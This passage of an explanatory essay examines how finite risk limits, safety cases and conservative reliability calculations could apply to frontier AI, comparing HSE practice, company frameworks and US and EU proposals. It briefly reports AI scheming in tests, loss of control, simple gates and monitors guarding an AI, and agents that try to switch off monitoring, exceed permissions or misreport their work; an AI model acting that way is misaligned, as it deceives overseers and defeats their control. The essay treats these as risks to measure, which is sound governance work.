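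The limit for accidents that kill 50 people is more relevant, though HSE designed it only for industrial sites. A common way to extend such a limit to larger accidents is to lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. For eight billion deaths, that gives a maximum yearly chance of about 1 in 800 billion, which is 8,000 times stricter than Stuart Russell's proposed limit of 1 in 100 million. No developer could produce evidence that a system meets that limit, so extending the rule this way would amount to demanding zero risk.

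The cost-benefit calculation is no more useful. At a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone, the expected loss is 80 million deaths a year. At £2 million each, that is £160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. ALARP would then require any precaution that people could afford, including not building the system. The £2 million figure also comes from small changes in individual risk, and nobody has shown that it is meaningful for the whole of humanity at once. Multiplying it by everyone alive at least avoids the paradoxes of treating extinction as infinitely bad, but it gives a developer little practical guidance.

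According to HSE's framework, society may find some consequences too extreme to risk, "however small the likelihood". This is the closest the framework comes to demanding zero risk, and campaigners for a ban on superintelligence could reasonably cite it. But HSE would respond by considering a ban on the activity, not by asking the operator to prove that nothing can go wrong. Its examples of bans are much more ordinary. Britain prohibited the dye-making chemical 2-naphthylamine, for example, because it is a potent carcinogen and very hard to contain.

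The Commission's alternative was to let a company take the risk and pay for any harm. That can't work for harm on this scale, because no company could compensate a whole continent, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay. The upper limit on risk therefore matters more for AI than for a chemical plant, which raises the question of who should set it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim. But most of the people an AI developer could harm have no vote in the country that regulates it, whereas the ministers who judged the risk at Canvey Island answered to a Parliament that the island's residents had helped to elect.

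## Limits and claims that AI developers could be held to

A finite standard for AI needs four parts. Somebody sets a limit on the risk, the developer argues that its system is within the limit, the developer states how much it doubts that argument, and everyone agrees in advance what will happen if the evidence changes. Each part is harder for an AI developer than for the owner of the wet staircase, whose standard would fit on one sheet of paper. The council officer might allow one fall in 20 years. The owner might supply evidence that falls happen once in 27 years, say they are only 90% sure of it, and promise to close the stairs for inspection after any fall.

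### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

AI developers prefer capability thresholds because they can test a model's capabilities more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause. But a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the developer is accepting. Koessler and colleagues would keep capability thresholds for most decisions and use a risk threshold, a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, to help decide where to set them. To derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, analysts need a risk model, which describes the steps from a capability to a harm.

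Suppose a government decides that a new model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts expect two groups a year to use the model to attempt one, so the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 2,000. Biologists work out what a model would have to do to help that much, such as guiding a novice through certain laboratory steps, and that ability becomes the capability threshold. If the developer adds filters that stop nine in ten of these groups, the model can raise the chance of success by ten times as much, or 1 in 200, for each group that gets past them and still be within the limit.

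These numbers are invented, but a critic could challenge each one separately. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. Companies and intelligence agencies would need to do the calculation together, because a company knows what its model can do, while the agencies know more about who might misuse it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, to make the result harder to rig.

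Small choices of wording can change how strict a limit is. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the same total. An AI regulator that applied the same separate limit to each danger would allow more total risk whenever it added a danger to the list. The period a limit covers also matters. A limit on harm within 12 months suits a company's yearly planning, but it would miss a weapon that takes three years to build.

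Other industries give little guidance on how high to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, for moving dangerous goods in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. If AI developers could choose which precedent to follow, one could set a limit 100,000 times looser than another's.

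That is one reason to want someone other than AI developers to choose the acceptable level of risk. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The letter, on the website of the advocacy group ARI (2026), asks Congress to empower the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. It doesn't propose a figure for acceptable risk, so a government that sets the standards will have to choose one.

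### What twelve companies had written down

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks published by 12 companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

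None of the 12 companies had stated a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Some had described the severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI used a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion for certain kinds of misuse. But neither said whether it would accept a 1 in 10 chance of such harm or only 1 in a million. Google DeepMind declined to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned AI, calling them exploratory. No company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards either, for example that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them should succeed.

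The scores measure documents, and a company might behave better or worse than its document suggests. Several companies have also changed their frameworks since the study. Scoring involves judgement, and SaferAI, the non-profit that ran the study, had helped write the framework that came third. But anyone can check whether a document contains a probability, so the finding about risk tolerance doesn't depend much on the scoring.

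Vague frameworks may also be legally safer for companies. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A developer that promises to "consider" a pause is harder to fine than one that promises to pause at a stated level of risk. A law that enforces companies' own frameworks should also specify what the frameworks must contain, or it will penalise the developers that make the most precise commitments.

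### Arguing that a system is within the limit

Once there is a limit, the developer needs an argument that its system meets it. Safety cases for the most capable AI models usually contain one of three arguments: the model can't cause the harm, safeguards would prevent it, or the model wouldn't try to cause it. The first is the easiest to test, but it fails as soon as the model gains that ability.

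Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" from older industries but left out much of the method. In their account, AI safety cases mostly begin when a finished model is ready for release, and amount to saying that testers found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers consider an engine safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design, and firing birds at it is one check among many. A comparable case for an AI model would start before training, with choices such as whether to remove dangerous biology from the training data, and continue until the developer retires the model.

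They also want developers to keep a log of hazards and to name a person who accepts each residual risk. Their example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported cutting the rate of scheming in their tests from over 10% to under 1%. A developer that kept such a log would record the remaining scheming as a residual risk, and someone would have to decide whether to accept it or pay for more work.

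Feakins and colleagues' own example also has a weakness, because its top claim, that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", is too absolute for any amount of evidence to establish. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case involves gathering evidence throughout development. Haddon-Cave's findings about the Nimrod suggest that both sides are right, since its safety case was bad and nobody noticed until the aircraft was lost.

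In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to bring the whole safety argument together. Habli also co-wrote the criticism, so the two papers aren't independent. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The top layer is an ethical argument about who benefits from a system and who bears the risk, and it rules out arrangements in which some people bear only risk. The next layer covers the whole system in its setting, including the people who operate it. The arguments below that are about the AI models inside the system.

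One example is a satellite that uses AI to spot wildfires. The emergency service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, raise the alarm within three hours of its start, identify 95% of the fires the satellite's instrument picks up, and give no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Each requirement allows some error, and a season of records would show whether the system had met them all. Two of the requirements also conflict, because a more sensitive detector misses fewer fires but raises more false alarms. Demanding zero missed fires would therefore flood the fire brigade with false alarms.

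The method works best when designers know what the AI is for. The argument for a general-purpose model, which may end up in a chatbot or a power station, relies on templates that Habli and colleagues describe as preliminary. They also concede that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a form of regulation. British nuclear operators adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after a reactor fire at Windscale, and other industries followed after their own disasters, largely because the idea seemed sensible. The idea probably is sensible, but a regulator that requires safety cases for AI should also check whether they find problems that testing alone would miss.

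### When doubt outweighs the claim

Suppose a developer is 99% confident that its payment agent makes a serious error in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks. Citing only the 1 in 10,000 figure in the safety case could understate the risk, because there is still a 1% chance that the error rate is higher, and the developer hasn't said how much higher. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out the worst risk consistent with a statement of this kind.

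Let *y* be the claimed error rate and *x* the doubt about the claim. With probability 1 − *x* the claim is true, and the worst possibility is then that the error rate is exactly *y*. With probability *x* the claim is false, and the worst possibility is that the agent gets every task wrong, an error rate of 1. The chance of an error on the next task is the average of these two rates, weighted by their probabilities:

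(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

With *y* = 0.0001 and *x* = 0.01, this comes to 0.0101, or about 1 in 99. That is about 100 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt about the claim. If the developer claimed one error in a billion tasks with the same 99% confidence, the worst case would still be 1 in 100. To bring the worst case down to 1 in 1,000, the developer would need to be 99.91% confident in the original claim of one error in 10,000 tasks.

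Nobody really expects the agent to get every task wrong, and a single successful test rules that out. As clean tests accumulate, the worst case consistent with the developer's beliefs and the test record improves quickly. Bishop and colleagues calculated it for a claim of at most one failure in 2,000:

| Tests without a failure | Worst case if 90% confident | Worst case if 99% confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
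| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 2,000 |

The worst-case figure holds only if the tests resemble real use and the testers recognise every failure. Even then, it never falls below 1 in 2,000, because the developer has stated no belief about lower rates. It also applies only to the next task, so someone planning to run the agent a million times needs a separate calculation.

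These results look much better than those from the rule of three, by which 100 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 100. The difference comes entirely from the developer's confidence before testing. That confidence has to be based on something other than the tests, such as a simple design or a good record with similar products, and a sceptic should ask what the basis is.

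British regulators faced this problem when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. The software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in this figure. Reviewers went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could justify claiming higher reliability for a simpler backup system that used no software. Later tests supported the 1 in 1,000 figure.

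Moving a limit after seeing the evidence is usually a bad sign, but here the reviewers had to show that the whole plant still met its own requirement. But Bishop and colleagues, one of whom chaired a study group on such software after the licensing, recall that nobody could say how confident the assessors were in the 1 in 1,000 figure, or how confident they needed to be. Members of that group suggested that operators should be "as confident as reasonably practicable" as well as reducing risk to ALARP, but by 2011 nobody had taken this up.

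### The probability of perfection

An engineer may find it easier to believe that a very simple program has no faults than that a complicated one fails only once in a billion hours. Claiming that a program is fault-free means claiming that it poses zero risk. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, make this claim honest by attaching a probability to it. For instance, an engineer could say that there is a 99% chance that the program is fault-free.

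"Perfect" means that the program will never cause a critical failure, however long it runs. A program that meets its specification can still fall short of this, as the spending gate did when it accepted fake refunds. A single fault refutes the claim. If assessors find one, Littlewood and Rushby would have the engineers replace the whole component, because they could no longer claim that a patched program is perfect.

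The method is most useful when a simple component guards a complicated one. Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two complicated programs, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. But whether the gate contains a fault doesn't vary from one input to the next. Let *a* be the chance that the agent attempts a harmful payment on a given task, and *b* the chance that the gate is imperfect. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect gate lets every harmful payment through. A harmful payment then gets through only if the agent attempts one *and* the gate is imperfect, so the chance is at most

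*a* × *b*

A shared cause, such as a mistaken idea of what counts as harmful, could still make both parts fail at once, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term for it. In their example, the complicated part fails once in 1,000 demands, the simple part has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and shared causes add 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the first two and adding the third gives a total of 2 in 100,000. Making the simple part's code more trustworthy could at best halve this total, because half of it comes from shared causes.

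A probability of perfection also limits the risk of failure over long periods of use. If a gate has a 99% chance of being perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1%, whether it handles a thousand payments or a trillion. An ordinary failure rate can't give that assurance, because even a tiny rate produces failures eventually.

The 99% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Rushby chose a cautious figure because, they admit, there was no experience of assessing such probabilities. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating record of similar earlier systems. An assessor's beliefs about the two parts may also be linked, since someone who is wrong about the agent may be wrong about the gate for the same reason. Littlewood and a colleague found that a cautious way to allow for this is to multiply the claims and add the doubts.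 If an assessor is 95% confident that *a* is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that *b* is, the assessor can be 85% confident that the product is below 1 in 100 million.

Nobody could credibly claim that a large AI model, or a second model that monitors it, is perfect. So the method helps only where engineers can put something simple between the AI and the harm, as they can with payments.

### Releasing a system in stages

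The safety case is most likely to be badly wrong when a system is new. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft with a claimed accident rate of 1 in a billion flights. If assessors are 99% confident in the claim, and sure that the rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000 even if the claim is false, the chance of an accident on the next flight could be as high as 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and 99% confidence in an even lower rate would hardly reduce this risk.

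They therefore recommend releasing new systems cautiously, in small numbers, and watching for near misses as well as accidents. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that its agent fails in no more than 1 in 100,000 runs. Before anyone uses the agent, the worst-case chance of failure on the next run is 1 in 5. After 1,000 runs without a failure, it is about 1 in 10,000, and after 10,000, about 1 in 54,000. The developer could start with 1,000 runs for a few customers who know the risk, and expand only as the worst-case chance of failure falls.

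Staged release works less well for AI than for aircraft. A developer that replaces its model every few months has to start again each time, unless it can argue that the new model is similar enough to the old one. The early customers may not be typical, and criminals may wait for the full release. A staged release limits the number of people harmed by ordinary failures, but it doesn't protect against a catastrophe that a single copy could cause, such as helping someone make a weapon that spreads by itself. The developer has to deal with that kind of failure before the first stage.

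Someone also has to decide which events will halt the expansion. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, had four triggers for a "critical safety incident", three of which required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal. Triggers that don't require harm make sense, because O-ring erosion harmed nobody until it destroyed a shuttle, but they need exact definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting "critical" cyber incidents, officials still hadn't settled what the word covered.

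A developer's risk report should also state its date, the model version it describes, and an expiry date. Anthropic has promised regular risk reports, but if a report has no expiry date, customers may keep relying on it after the company has changed the model or outsiders have found new ways to misuse it.

Outsiders have to be able to check these reports. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff calls for a law that would put independent monitors inside AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a House draft from June that would have had a federal centre license outside auditors and fined developers $1 million per violation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given leading developers until 31 December 2026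 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors have a reason to please the developer that hires them. The FRONTIER Act's July text tried to address this by having Congress's own auditors report each year on whether the new auditing profession was still independent.

Liability gives developers a reason to guard against harms that no rule lists. Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for developers, and Hashim and colleagues report that a draft House bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make them liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A developer facing such claims has to care about its true failure rate, regardless of what it claims in its safety case. Liability is a weaker deterrent for larger harms, because a company can't pay damages beyond what it owns.

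### Who has to prove what

All these methods leave some doubt, so the result often depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose honest experts' estimates of the yearly chance that a model will cause a catastrophe range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. The developer can't show that the model is within the limit, and the government can't show that it isn't. The model stays off the market if the developer has the burden of proof, and goes on sale if the government does.

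Proposals in the United States divide the burden differently. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate negotiators' draft, under which the government could block a model it judged unsafe and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

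A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, is at the other end of the range. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

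| Proposal | What someone has to do | If the evidence is inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | Developer obtains approval | Model probably stays unreleased |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Government judges the model unsafe, and developer may go to court | Depends on how far judges defer to the government |
| SAFE AI Act's emergency power | Government finds a serious and immediate danger | Government probably can't use the power |
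| Anthropic's leaked draft | Government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Developer may release the model |

None of these proposals explicitly requires zero risk. The MONITOR Act could require it in practice if officials refused approval whenever any doubt remained. Fear of blame would push them to refuse, as it does the council officer. A written risk limit above zero therefore matters more when approval is required.

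A rule that requires the government to prove imminent catastrophe has the opposite weakness. It has some value because it protects companies from arbitrary officials. But the developer has most of the evidence the government would need, and a risk can be large without being imminent. An annual 1% chance of disaster would be far above any limit that HSE uses, yet a judge might reasonably decide that the disaster was not imminent.

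Deadlines can also shift the burden of an unfinished evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a proposed framework in which a federal centre must evaluate each model before release but can't block it, and the developer may go ahead if the centre doesn't finish in time. If the centre had too few staff to meet the deadline, developers could still release their models. If the rule instead kept each model off the market until the centre had finished, the same shortage would result in an accidental ban.

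The European Union takes a middle course. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. Under the code's safety and security chapter, published in 2025, each company defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model in question hasn't reached. The company must justify its criteria for accepting risk and leave a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

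So the company has to make an argument, but it also chooses the limit. The code is more demanding than the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, because officials can ask why the company set a tier where it did. It still doesn't require a probability, so two companies could accept very different risks and both comply.

### Numbers without failure data

Applying this procedure to loss of control over an advanced AI requires numerical estimates for events that have never happened. A critic can fairly say that this is worse than having no numbers, because the limit comes from another industry, the risk model from guesswork and the 99% from somebody's intuition, yet the result looks like engineering. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the uncertainty to get the answer it wants, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

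The conservative calculation gives some protection because it treats ignorance as a high risk instead of a low one. Suppose a company claims to meet Stuart Russell's limit of a 1 in 100 million chance per year of losing control, and is 90% confident in its argument. Its worst-case risk is 1 in 10. Readers can see from that figure that the company has not shown that it meets the limit. They might have missed this if the report had called the risk "very low".

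A company could claim 99.999999% confidence in a safety claim instead of 90%, but outsiders can test that figure against its record. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini et al., 2025) observes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident rates often turn out to be wrong for reasons other than bad faith, and recommends that regulators study how often and how badly such claims have failed in each industry. If a company's last 20 safety claims all held up, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 21 in 22 chance, or about 95%, that the next one will. To justify 99.99% from its record alone, the company would need about 10,000 successful claims. No AI developer has nearly that many, and for most claims about catastrophes, nobody has been able to check whether they were right or merely untested.

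This answers the charge of false comfort, but if every developer of a powerful model has to report a worst case of 5% or 10%, nobody can use the figure to tell a careful company from a careless one. Assessors could replace the assumption that a wrong claim means certain disaster with a milder one. Bishop and colleagues did this for aircraft, where they could look up how badly earlier claims had failed, but for loss of control the milder figure would be another guess.

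The critic is therefore largely right about the most extreme risks. Numbers can show that a safety claim lacks support, but they can't yet show that a system is safe enough. Koessler and colleagues take a similar view. They suggest that crossing a risk threshold could lead to further tests, or a report to the company's board or a regulator with veto power, instead of deciding the matter automatically.

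Developers can start collecting the missing data by counting how often an agent tries to switch off its monitoring, exceed its permissions or misreport what it did. If such attempts rise from one in 100,000 runs to one in 10,000 between two versions of a model, a regulator has good reason to halt the next stage of release, even though nobody knows what share of the attempts could have led to disaster.
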